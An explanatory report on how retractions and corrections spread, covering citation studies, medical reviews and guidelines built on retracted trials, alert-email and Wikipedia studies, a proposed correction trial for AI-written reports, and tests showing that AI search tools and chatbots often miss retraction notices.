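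### Testing the model on real papers

*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) tested one implication of the model. If a retraction spreads best when many people know the claim, retracting a famous paper should reduce its citations more than retracting an obscure one.

They took 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 and matched them with 651,829 unretracted papers. Unlike Mohasel Arjomandi, they matched on the number of citations up to the retraction year, as well as on journal, field and year of publication. They then compared citations over the next five years for papers that started with 0, 1 to 8, 9 to 30, or more than 30 citations.

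The most cited papers lost the most citations, and all the differences between groups were significant. Part of this is arithmetic, since a paper that would have received only two citations cannot lose 40. So the team also compared the percentage lost. Among papers with any earlier citations, this percentage also grew with the number of earlier citations, but only the difference between the group with 1 to 8 and the group with more than 30 was significant. Highly cited papers also got more attention in the news and on social media around the time of their retraction.

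These results support the idea that people spread a retraction more when they know the original paper, but they don't test the effect of delay. In the model, a claim becomes better known only as time passes, but a real paper can become famous in a week because of its subject, its journal or its authors. Memon and colleagues found that the time between publication and retraction had no significant effect on the attention that the retraction received. Citations may also have dropped because journals and reporters work harder to publicise the retraction of a well-known paper.

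In *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) matched each of 144 retracted articles that had at least four news mentions after the retraction with three retracted articles that had none. Citations of the publicized articles increased after the retraction, while citations of the others did not change significantly. If publicity helps a retraction spread, citations of the publicized articles should have fallen faster.

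Memon and colleagues compared retracted papers with unretracted ones, so they could estimate the effect of retraction, whereas Zheng and colleagues compared retracted papers only with each other. Zheng and colleagues also did not separate citations that criticise a paper from those that rely on it. News coverage may prompt editorials and articles on research ethics that cite the paper as a warning, as many later authors did with Wakefield's. Other people may discover the paper through the coverage and cite it without seeing the retraction notice. Someone would have to read the citing sentences to find out which happened more often.

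### Notices attached to the document

The model assumes that people believe a claim before they learn that it was retracted. That fits conversation, but a reader who opens a paper with "RETRACTED:" in its title sees the claim and the warning together and can go straight from neutral to retracted, which the model rules out. Many retracted papers now carry such a warning. According to *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research*, publishers had watermarked 93.5% of 108 retracted studies in that field.

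An experiment suggests that retraction warnings can work on people who have no opinion yet. *Enable people to identify science news based on retracted articles* (2023) showed people social media posts about science news based on retracted papers, and gave only the treatment group information about the retraction. On a claim about diet, 68% of participants had neither agreed nor disagreed beforehand. The posts made the control group more likely to believe the claim, while the treatment group came to disagree. Most people initially agreed with a claim about eating mindlessly at the cinema, and the retraction information again moved the treatment group towards disagreement. On masks, people were already confident, and neither version of the posts changed their minds.

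Some participants in the treatment group who moved from no opinion to disagreement may have gone too far, since a retracted claim, like OpenAI's withdrawn theorems, may only be unsupported. A retraction notice could prevent this by stating whether the claim is false or only unsupported.

If the notice is attached to the document, early retraction also protects future readers, an advantage the model leaves out. Suppose 100 people a month read a report for ten months. If the lab adds a notice after two months, 200 people have read the report without a warning and 800 will see one. If it waits eight months, the numbers are reversed. The model predicts that news of a late retraction travels better, so suppose it reaches 40% of those who read the report before the notice, compared with 20% for an early retraction. Early retraction still leaves 160 people misinformed, and late retraction leaves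 480.

The model's assumption still holds for people who never open the marked document. Zheng and colleagues note that researchers may use a copy they downloaded before the retraction or find the paper on a preprint server that doesn't show the notice. LaCroix and colleagues point out that authors often take citations from other papers' reference lists. They can then repeat a claim without seeing the notice on the original. These researchers have to hear about the retraction some other way.

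LaCroix and colleagues suggest that journals and academic search engines, which their model does not include, should keep sharing retractions. A source connected to everyone that never stopped doing so would push the network back towards the case where false beliefs eventually disappear. They complain that Google Scholar often shows a retracted paper in its results without the retraction.

### How far a corrected claim still shapes belief

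People can keep using information in their reasoning after hearing that it has been retracted, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment. Participants read a made-up news report about a waterworks that shut down after workers found dead fish in the water. The report blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then says that there is no evidence against the company and that it followed all the rules. Participants still tend to agree that the company dumped the chemicals and should take responsibility.

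Misinformation continues to influence people after it is corrected, but the size of this effect is uncertain. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, corrections do not entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The remaining effect was small (a correlation of 0.05). Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's view of the world and came from the source of the original error. Corrections from the source also work better in the network model, but because they reach more people, whereas in the experiments they convinced more of the people who saw them.

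In the abstract of their 2023 meta-analysis of experiments, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín reported that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were, on average, not successful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, argue that this result came from averaging two different effects.

The correction effect compares people who saw misinformation and a correction with people who saw only the misinformation. The persistence effect compares corrected people with people who never saw the misinformation. If a correction removes half of a false belief, the first comparison shows a success and the second an equally large failure. The meta-analysis counted successes as positive and failures as negative, so the average was near zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds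 and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five that remain would suggest that the diet did nothing.

In separate estimates, Simmons found that corrections reduced false belief by 0.48 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), but that people who had been corrected still believed the misinformation 0.39 standard deviations more than people who had never seen it. If both figures applied to the same people, corrections would have removed a little over half of the false belief. But the figures come mostly from different experiments, and Simmons advises against citing averages of such varied studies at all.

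Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, agree that corrections have some effect, which they put at 0.39. They defend the combined figure because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, and because each measure looked biased on its own. Studies in which corrections failed seemed to be missing from the literature, probably because researchers had not published them. If so, the true effect is smaller than 0.39. The two sides also disagree about how readers understood the original paper. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 citing papers that used it to argue that corrections have little or no effect, while Chan and Albarracin counted six.

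The meta-analysis was itself corrected after its authors found mistakes in how they had coded some results. The average fell from 0.19 to 0.11, but the main conclusion didn't change. Several later papers had already quoted 0.19, and their readers will continue to see that figure.

These experiments don't show why people under-react to a correction. They may distrust its source, forget it or have political reasons to ignore it. They may also sometimes be right to keep part of the belief. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) removed most of these reasons by using coloured balls.

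In their experiment, a box contains one "truth ball", which is either blue or yellow, and several "noise balls", half of them blue and half yellow. Participants try to work out the colour of the truth ball. On each draw, they see the ball's colour but not whether it is the truth ball or a noise ball, and the ball then goes back in the box. After a few draws, they either see another draw or learn whether an earlier ball was noise. Learning that it was noise is the retraction.

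Suppose there are four noise balls and participants begin at 50%. If the truth ball is blue, three of the five balls are blue, and if it is yellow, only two are. Drawing a blue ball should therefore raise the probability that the truth ball is blue to 60%. Drawing a yellow ball next should bring it back to 50%, and so should learning that the blue ball was noise, because the blue draw then gives no information about the truth ball. Although the two messages are equally strong evidence, participants changed their beliefs about half as much after a retraction as after a new draw. In this example, if a yellow draw brought someone back to 50%, a retraction would bring them only to about 55%.

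Gonçalves and colleagues think retractions are harder to process. To use one, a person has to remember what the earlier evidence implied and work out what to believe without it. Participants took longer over retractions, made more mistakes and gave more varied answers. The result held among participants who understood the task well. A correction might therefore work better if its writer did some of that reasoning for the reader. For example, "The diesel bus burns 40 litres, not 50, so the saving is €21,000 a year and not €30,000" is easier to use than a notice that claim 1 was wrong.

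The effect of a correction also changes with time. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) varied the delay between a correction and the test of its effect, and found that simple reminders made the effects of corrections last significantly longer. A lab could repeat an important correction in its next report on the subject.

### Does speed help?

The evidence on how quickly to retract is mixed. In the network model, some delay helps when news of a retraction has to spread by conversation. When the notice is on the document itself, speed is better because the notice protects every later reader. The experiment with balls also supports speed. Participants adjusted more when the retraction concerned the most recent draw, since they could go back to what they had believed just before it. Someone who hears of an error the day after reading a report may likewise find it easier to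 undo than someone who has spent a year building on it. But the experiment measured recency by the number of draws in between, not by days, and its participants had no careers at stake.

Journals can't provide much evidence about fast retractions because they make so few of them. *Self-correction in science* found a median of two years and a mean of 3.9 years between publication and retraction. For the retracted clinical trials in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, the median was 21.3 months, and a quarter took about seven and a half years or longer. OpenAI withdrew its three manuscripts in less than a day, and Roberts withdrew the UHERO report in eight days. Comparing the effects of two-year and four-year delays may reveal little about how the effects of a one-day delay differ from those of a one-month delay.

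Comparing fast and slow retractions is also unfair, because the papers differ in other ways. According to earlier research that Zheng and colleagues cite, journals take about two years to retract a paper for an honest mistake and up to 40 months for misconduct. In their own data, articles with heavy news coverage before retraction were retracted sooner. If quickly retracted papers lose more citations, the reason could be the speed, the type of error or the publicity.

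A randomised trial could separate these. It would be wrong to leave a known error unmarked just for a trial, but a lab with more errors than its staff can handle has to correct some later than others anyway. Suppose an audit finds 600 errors of similar importance in separate reports, and staff can confirm and correct 20 a week. The lab could correct any dangerous errors first, outside the trial, and order the rest by lottery. Chance alone would then decide which readers got a correction in the first week and which in the thirtieth.

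Publishers could run a similar test on retractions that are already public. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, randomised retracted papers to test whether alerting citing authors reduces later citations. Publishers could use the same design to test the timing of alerts, sending them immediately for half of the papers and after six months for the other half, while keeping the retraction notice on every paper throughout.

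The trial's result could depend on which outcome it measures. Counting only the people who are wrong at the end might favour a late correction, as the network model does. The trial should instead count every document and decision that relied on the false claim from the day of release, including those from before the correction. People who don't know which group a report belongs to should read the citing passages, because a citation that criticises the error is a success. It would also help to survey people who read the report before the correction separately from those who read it afterwards. The difference will appear among the later readers if speed mainly works by protecting new readers, and among the earlier readers if it works because people revise a recent belief more easily.

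Such a trial would need hundreds of reports, because a single heavily cited one could swing an average in either direction. In the sample of 397 retracted papers, one paper received 29% of all the late citations. The share of reports whose false claim was later used at least once would be a steadier measure, though it would count a report that misled one person the same as a report that misled a thousand.

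## Do corrections reach the documents built on an error?

Even if a retraction stopped all new citations of a paper, it would not change the older documents that rely on it. Someone has to find those documents, work out whether the error affects them, and correct them if it does. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from medicine, where researchers can trace a trial to the reviews that include it and then to the guidelines for doctors that expert committees write from those reviews.

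### Retracted trials inside medical reviews

A systematic review gathers all the studies its authors can find on a question. Many reviews include meta-analyses, often one for each outcome. A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one weighted average.

The VITALITY study, published in the BMJ in 2025 as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, measured how much these averages depend on retracted trials. The team searched 82,398 citations of 1,330 retracted randomised trials from the Retraction Watch Database. They found 4,095 meta-analyses, in 847 systematic reviews, that had used data from at least one of the trials. They could reproduce the published result from the same data for 3,902 of the meta-analyses. They then removed the retracted trials and recalculated the averages.

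| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

A change of direction means a treatment that had looked better than the alternative now looked worse, or the reverse. About four in five meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance. The typical meta-analysis contained one retracted trial among about six studies. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses with ten studies as for those with 20 or more.

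These figures show how much the results depended on the retracted trials, not how many results were false, because removing a sound trial can also change a fragile average. The direction changed about as often when the journal had retracted a trial for reasons unrelated to its data (8.0%) as when the data were at fault (8.5%).

In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted, leaving no results to combine. The team treated this as a special case of a changed result, and these meta-analyses probably make up most of the 218 that changed in both direction and significance. A smaller study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, summarised by the medical reference site GPnotebook, found that significance changed in 18 of 173 meta-analyses (10%).

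Only 312 of the 1,330 retracted trials appeared in a meta-analysis, but the team estimates that each of those affected about three reviews. A lab with many errors to correct could therefore prevent much of the harm by first finding and correcting the few that others have built on.

The VITALITY team also looked for guidelines that used the reviews whose conclusions had changed most, and found 157 guideline documents that drew on 68 such reviews. Probably fewer than 157 contain a wrong recommendation, because a guideline can cite a review for something the retracted trials did not affect. For example, a 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery cites a review that compared the drugs droperidol and granisetron. Journals later retracted 16 of the 19 trials in that comparison, and the result reversed without them, but the guideline had not used that result. The guideline did cite the review as evidence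 that such drugs are safe, and journals retracted all eight of the review's trials that compared droperidol with a placebo for dizziness, one of its side effects.

A letter to the BMJ, *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*, argues that counting affected reviews and guidelines is not enough, because some outcomes matter much more to patients than others. A changed result for deaths is more serious than one for mild nausea.

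Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38%) appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they used. Some had probably been written before the retraction, but a late check would have caught many of the retracted trials. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* recommends that authors check the status of every included study again just before publication. The other 523 reviews appeared before any of their trials were retracted, so only a later correction could have helped their readers.

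### Twelve fraudulent trials

*An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers* (Avenell, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) examined one case in detail to see whether documents built on flawed research get corrected. A research group in Japan had published 33 trials on preventing fractures, mostly in older people with conditions such as stroke, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease. Avenell and her colleagues had raised concerns about all 33, and journals later retracted most of them for reasons that included fabricated data. The 2019 study focused on 12 of the trials, which reported hip fractures and had appeared in influential journals.

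By August 2016, other publications had cited the 12 trial reports 1,158 times. The team looked closely at the 68 citing publications most likely to affect patients or research: 27 reviews, nine guidelines and similar documents, and 32 reports of other trials. Four of the reviews had cited the fraudulent trials but left out their data, in some cases because the reviewers already distrusted it. Of the remaining 32 reviews and guidelines, the team judged that 13 would probably change their findings if the fraudulent trials were removed and 11 probably would not, and could not tell for the other eight.

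In November 2018, the team checked whether anyone had reassessed the 68 publications and found one reassessment, which led to a correction. Journals had retracted ten of the 12 trials more than a year earlier and the 11th about a month earlier. The 12th retraction came in 2019. Some authors therefore had little time to react, but this does not explain why only one of the 68 publications had changed.

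The exception was a 2006 meta-analysis of vitamin K. It had found that people who took the vitamin had much lower odds of a hip fracture, with an odds ratio of 0.23 (1 would mean no difference). The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.12 to 0.47. Without the three fraudulent trials, the corrected odds ratio was 0.30 and the interval was 0.05 to 1.74. The estimate had changed little, but the data were now compatible with vitamin K preventing nearly all hip fractures or making them considerably more common.

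The meta-analysis had already reported this second result in 2006, after excluding three trials that came from a single centre and had unusually high-risk patients. Japan's 2011 osteoporosis guideline, published years before any retraction, then cited the meta-analysis as its only evidence that vitamin K prevents fractures and did not mention this caveat.

Corrections cannot undo some effects of the 12 trials. Eight later trials cited them among their reasons for the research. The largest gave 2,919 people B vitamins or a placebo for two years and found no effect on osteoporotic fractures. The fraudulent results may also have discouraged research. Avenell and colleagues could find no trials in which other groups tested bisphosphonates, a common type of bone drug, in patients with stroke, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease.

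### Emailing the authors of reviews and guidelines

Reviews and guidelines may go uncorrected because their authors don't know that trials they relied on were retracted. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested this in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines* by telling them. Starting from 27 retracted trials by one research group, they found 88 reviews and guidelines that had used the trials as evidence without acknowledging the retractions. Two researchers independently judged how removing the trials would affect each publication. They expected the findings of 45 to change, 39 of them substantially.

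For each publication, the team chose at random whether to email only the contact author or as many as three authors. They also copied in the journal's editor for a randomly chosen half of the publications, independently of the first assignment. Each email listed the retracted trials and included a copy of the recipient's publication with those trials highlighted. If nobody answered, the team wrote again, up to three times in all. Two of the 88 publications had been dealt with before the emails went out, so the team sent emails only about the other 86.

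Replies came back about 44 of the 86 publications (51%). Writing to three authors brought a reply for 62% of publications, compared with 40% for writing to the contact author alone. Copying in the editor made no significant difference (52% compared with 48%).

A year later, nine of the 86 publications (10%) had been corrected. Writing to more people had produced more replies but no more corrections, although nine corrections are too few to detect a modest difference. Authors were also no more likely to act when the retracted trials had a larger effect on their findings. Readers had been alerted in only four of the 39 publications with substantially affected findings.

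Even the nine corrections were easy to miss. Five were letters to the journal, three were notices and one was a retraction. In five of the nine cases, the original publication had no link to the letter or notice, so a reader who opened the review would not have learned of the correction.

The replies help explain why so little changed. For 12 publications, the authors thought the retracted trials had little or no effect, though the team had expected a substantial effect on three of these. Other authors said that their review was too old to be worth revising, that the retraction came after they published, or that they didn't have the resources to redo the analysis. Some asked what they should do, but there was no official guidance. In four cases, the contact author had known about a retraction and had not told readers.

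Every group in the trial received emails, so it can't show how many of the nine corrections the emails caused. For comparison, *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a trial they had used was retracted. Those reviews covered other subjects, so the emails may have doubled the correction rate or had a smaller effect. About nine in ten publications in the trial remained uncorrected.

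### RetractoBot

A much larger trial tested whether emails prevent new citations. DeVito and colleagues at the University of Oxford built RetractoBot, a program that tells researchers by email that a paper they cited has been retracted. They randomly assigned retracted papers to two groups. The program emailed researchers who had cited any of the 7,958 papers in the first group, and emailed nobody about the 7,963 papers in the second. It delivered 246,749 emails in January and February 2024.

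The team waited three months so that articles already in press could appear, then counted new citations for a year. The citation rates in the two groups were almost identical, with an estimated difference of −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041). If these are citations per paper, the emails prevented at most five or six citations a year for every 100 retracted papers, and may have prevented none.

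The emails included a survey question, and 80.6% of the 15,667 responses came from authors who had not known about any of the retractions listed in their email. Only about 6% of the emails got a response, so this share may not hold for all recipients. Citations of the retracted papers did not measurably fall, even though more than 12,000 responses came from authors who had just learned that a paper they had cited was retracted.

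One likely reason is that RetractoBot emailed people who had already cited a paper, while most new citations may come from people who haven't cited it before. Suppose 10% of a paper's new citations come from earlier citers, and the email persuades half of them to stop. Citations would then fall by only 5%, which this trial could easily miss. The result therefore suggests that emailing earlier citers does little to stop other people from citing the paper, but it doesn't show that researchers ignore such emails.

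The emails may also take longer to show an effect, since researchers can spend years on a project before they publish it. The trial's design includes a second count, planned for 24 months, according to the Bennett Institute's *RetractoBot* page. The main result doesn't show whether anyone corrected the articles they had already published, because the trial measured new citations.

### Retracted papers in Wikipedia

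Changing a journal article requires an editor's help, but almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so its articles should change quickly if permission is the main obstacle. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly Wikipedia's editors deal with retractions, using 824,079 past versions of 900 English articles. These articles cited 833 retracted papers, which gave 1,181 pairs of a retracted paper and an article citing it.

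In 608 of the pairs (51.5%), an editor added the citation before the retraction. In 237 (20.1%), an editor added it afterwards without mentioning the retraction in the text. Shi and colleagues suspect that these editors used saved copies of the papers or took references from other works, so they never saw the publisher's warning. In the remaining 336 pairs, the article mentioned the retraction from the start.

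Of the 845 citations that needed attention, editors had removed 464 (54.9%) by October 2024 and added a warning in the text to 103 (12.2%). The other 278 (32.9%) had neither. Half of the citations were still uncorrected after 3.68 years, counted from when the article cited the paper or when the journal retracted it, whichever came later. Editors were fastest in the physical sciences, with a median of 228 days. In the health sciences, where an error can affect someone's treatment, the median was about five years.

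Wikipedia's editors corrected a far larger share of documents than authors in the email trial did, but over a much longer period. The study counts any lasting removal of a citation as a correction, so its count may include citations that editors cut while rewriting a passage for other reasons. An editor can also delete a reference but keep the sentence it supported, which leaves readers with the claim and no source to check it against.

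RetractionBot, which is separate from RetractoBot, adds a warning to an article's reference list when a paper it cites has been retracted. Shi and colleagues did not count the warning as a correction, because many readers never look at the references. But once the program had flagged a citation, editors corrected it at 2.34 times the rate of similar citations without a flag. No other factor in the study had as strong a link with faster correction. The number of people who had edited an article made no significant difference to the correction rate.

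It is plausible that the flags caused the corrections, but nobody assigned them at random, so this is not proof. A flag stays on the page, where any editor who sees it can act on it, while an email goes to one author, who may be busy or have left the field.

### Marking a document before its authors respond

Avenell and colleagues concluded that email alerts are inadequate, and that publications citing retracted work should carry a mark until their authors have resolved the problem. Cochrane, which publishes many of the systematic reviews behind medical guidelines, has adopted a similar policy. It checks the studies included in its reviews against the Retraction Watch data and, when a review includes a retracted study, contacts that review's authors. It then posts a note on the review to tell readers that the study has been retracted and that the effect is being assessed.

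The authors then work out how much the retracted study contributed, repeat the analysis without it and judge whether the conclusions still hold. If they do, Cochrane updates the note to say so. If the editors have lost confidence in the conclusions, they may retract the review. Readers get a warning during this process even if the authors take months to reply.

Correcting the text takes longer. Cochrane requires authors to update the whole review rather than just delete the retracted study and republish, because the new date would suggest that they had also searched for recent research. *Systematic reviews and retractions* (Bero, 2025), by Cochrane's senior research integrity editor, lists authors' resources and willingness among the obstacles to the new process.

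Cochrane also has no fixed threshold for retracting a review. Some of the people it consulted would retract if 15% of the data came from a retracted study, others wanted more than 50%, and others thought retraction would rarely be right for this reason alone. This is much the same disagreement as the one over AI-written reports, except that it concerns documents that rely on the flawed work. Cochrane can use the note to warn readers before the disagreement is settled.

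### What this means for an AI-written report

In these studies, thousands of authors learned of retractions by email, but most did not go on to publish a correction. To do that, an author must decide that the error matters, redo the work, and persuade a journal to publish the result. Notifying people is the easier part of the task, so a lab that reports only how many users it has notified hasn't measured how many documents were corrected.

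The publisher of an AI-written report also may not know who has used it. RetractoBot could find citing authors only because the publisher Elsevier gave the team access to its citation database, Scopus. According to the Bennett Institute, no free and open database of all citations exists. Even Scopus would miss a council's briefing paper, a company's slides or a blog post, and people often copy a number from an online report without citing it.

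Suppose 200 documents repeat a false claim from a report. The lab finds 60 of them and writes to their authors, 10% of whom make the correction, as in the email trial. That fixes six documents, or 3%. Finding all 200 would raise the total to 20 at the same correction rate, while persuading all 60 known authors to act would raise it to 60. Finding more documents helps, but in this example the lab would gain more by making the correction easy to act on.

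A correction is less likely to reach a document when the error has passed through several others first. If a guideline is corrected only after the review it cites, and 10% of documents are corrected at each step, one guideline in 100 will change. Florez, Henriquez and Estupinan-Bohorquez found in *Retraction of Systematic Reviews and Clinical Practice Guidelines* that guidelines had cited 41 of 377 retracted systematic reviews. A lab should therefore try to contact the people at the end of the chain directly, rather than rely on each author to pass the correction on.

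A lab could also do better than these medical cases in two ways, the first of which is to report errors sooner. The reviews and guidelines in the email trial dated from 2003 to 2020, and some authors thought theirs were too old to revise. Someone who hears of an error within a week may still be writing the document that relies on it. The trial doesn't show whether such early notice helps. Authors with newer publications were no more likely to reply, but "newer" meant less than seven years old.

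The other is to do more of the work for the recipient. The emails in the trial identified the retracted trials but did not include the team's assessment of how much they mattered, so each author had to repeat the analysis to find out. A lab that has traced which claims depend on the error could send the corrected figure, a list of the conclusions it affects and a replacement sentence. An author could make that change in minutes, but nobody has tested whether more authors would make corrections if they received this information.

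### A trial on AI-written reports

A lab could test whether corrections reach these documents by using errors it has already confirmed in its published reports. It should choose errors that are easy to search for, such as an unusual wrong number. It should exclude any that could cause serious harm and correct those by every available means. Before the trial starts, independent searchers would look for documents that repeat each error, including documents that don't cite the report.

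Every report would get a public correction. The lab would then assign each error at random to one of four groups:

- The lab does nothing further until the trial ends.
- It emails the authors of the documents to say that the report contains an error.
- It emails them the passage in their own document that needs to change, the corrected claim and a suggested replacement.
- It asks whoever hosts each document to display a warning until the author responds.

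The lab should randomise by error rather than by document, because authors who repeat the same error may know or cite one another. If the lab emailed only some of them, the others could also learn of the correction, which would hide the effect of the emails.

After six months, readers who don't know which group a document belongs to would check whether it still contains the false claim, whether it carries a warning, and whether its author has corrected the conclusions that depended on the claim. The lab would count replies separately, because people may answer an email without changing their documents. If 5% of documents change without any email, the trial would need about 140 documents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. It would need more if many documents shared the same few errors.

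The searchers would repeat their search at the end, looking for documents they had missed or that had appeared since, to learn about users the lab didn't know of. If fewer new documents repeated the errors in one group than in another, the method used for that group would have slowed the spread beyond the people contacted. The search would still miss unpublished decisions, so the lab could ask a random sample of registered users whether they had relied on the claim and what they did when they learned it was wrong.

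If the email with a suggested replacement led to changes in half of the documents and the plain email led to changes in a tenth, the case for correcting single claims would be much stronger, because a publisher can suggest a replacement only if it knows which claims depend on which. If warnings from hosts worked best, labs should focus on agreements with the sites that hold the documents. If no group did much better than the public correction alone, time spent contacting users would be better spent checking the next report before release.

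## Do AI search and report tools notice retractions?

Readers who open a retracted paper on the publisher's website will usually see a banner or a label in the title. If they ask an AI tool about the subject instead, they may read only the tool's answer. That answer won't mention the retraction if the notice is lost at any of the several steps between the publisher and the answer.

### From the notice to the answer

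The publisher marks the article's web page and sends the change to databases such as Crossref and PubMed. An AI search tool copies records from these databases, or from the open web, into an index, a stored collection of titles, abstracts and sometimes full texts. When a user asks a question, the tool ranks the documents in its index and picks the passages that match best. It puts these passages into the prompt, the text that the language model works from, usually with a few details such as each document's title and year, and the model then writes the answer.

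MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes how librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, followed one retracted paper. The paper was about whether the drug tamoxifen suppresses the spread of breast cancer to the brain, and its journal retracted it on 12 May 2025. The retraction was marked by a red banner on the publisher's page and a large red warning on PubMed.

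The librarians then looked for the paper in three AI research tools. SciSpace still offered the original PDF with no watermark, probably because it had stored the file before the retraction. When they asked its chat function about a retraction, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." Consensus showed no warning either, though it linked to the publisher's page, which marked the paper as retracted. Elicit had the new PDF, and the plain-text version contained the word "RETRACTED" throughout, but Elicit's summary didn't mention the retraction.

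A retraction notice can also be in a tool's index but be left out of the prompt. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested academic search tools on two retracted papers in June 2025 and reported the results in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. The ordinary search page of one tool, scite, labelled a paper as retracted, but scite's AI assistant summarised the same paper without a warning. Another tool, Undermind, mentioned one retraction and missed the other. Tay found that Undermind identified a retraction when the title in its records included "RETRACTED". This gives some support to NISO's advice to put the word in the title, because the title is one of the few details usually kept with a passage.

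Tools are more likely to miss a retraction notice in a long report than in a short paper. A tool that takes a passage from page 40 may not pick up a notice that appears only on page 1. NISO recommends repeating the retraction date on every page, which makes it more likely that the tool will pick up the warning with the passage.

AI tools may not tell users about a retraction even when the notice is in the prompt. Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across it to ChatGPT (using o3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for a summary. Neither warned him about the retraction. Google's NotebookLM, which works only from the files a user provides, also tended to miss the stamp unless he asked directly whether the paper was retracted.

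### Chatbots that don't look anything up

The most widely reported test gave the model almost no chance of finding a retraction. The test, run in September 2024 and reported in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025), used 217 articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted about two-thirds of them, and most of the others had a correction, a replacement or an expression of concern. The researchers gave a small ChatGPT model, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, the title and abstract of each article and asked it 30 times to rate the research on the one-to-four-star scale the UK uses to assess its universities.

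None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. The model gave 73% of the articles an average rating between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). But the model could not search the web, and the team had removed retraction labels from the titles and had not asked it about retractions.

The team also accidentally submitted two articles whose abstracts had been replaced by retraction notices. These received average ratings of 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model may have rated them poorly because they were retracted, or because a retraction notice contains no research to rate.

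Asking a model directly whether an article has been retracted does not solve the problem if the model can't look anything up. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three offline models about 161 well-known retracted articles, and each wrongly said that more than 80% of them had not been retracted.

Chatbots available to the public did somewhat better, but not well enough to be useful. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test in which Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas in Brazil and his colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which were retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who tops Retraction Watch's list of authors with the most retractions. Another 50 were sound papers by Boldt,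 and the other 32 were by different people named J. Boldt.

On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers, compared with about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. This suggests that they relied partly on Boldt's reputation instead of checking each paper. At those rates, even a chatbot that found 25 of the 50 retracted papers would have flagged about ten sound ones, making roughly three in ten of its warnings wrong.

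When the team retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had changed to vague warnings, such as that a paper was "worth double-checking". Metze considers these warnings useless in practice because the user still has to look up the paper.

Two chatbots often mentioned the retraction in another 2025 test. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) chose 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked questions of the form "Which study concludes that...?", followed by the paper's finding. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in about 63% of those. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in 46%. Neither chatbot called any of 20 sound papers retracted.

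The choice of papers may have made the retractions easier to detect. Yao and colleagues found the papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so a chatbot that looked up the record would probably have found one of those words in the title.

The third model, DeepSeek-v3, used only one retracted paper, mainly because it seldom cited real papers. It invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. A test that only counts citations of retracted papers could make this look like the best result.

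### Tools made for research

A tool that searches the literature should be better at detecting retractions than a chatbot that relies on its training data. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues compared the two kinds in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), testing free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted articles: the ten most cited on Retraction Watch's list and five recent retractions.

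For each article, the researchers asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article itself. They then asked whether the article was retracted and, finally, why. They asked every question twice. They counted a tool as handling an article correctly only if it got all five answers right, and they marked vague wording such as "controversial" as wrong.

| Tool | Articles with all five answers right (of 15) | Articles that appeared in an overview without a warning (of 15) | Answers whose rating changed when repeated (of 75) |
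|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

None of the three tools sold for research handled any article correctly. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that such tools rely on their own databases and don't update them often enough, though the test could not establish the cause. OpenEvidence, a medical tool they analysed separately, got all five answers right for two of 13 articles.

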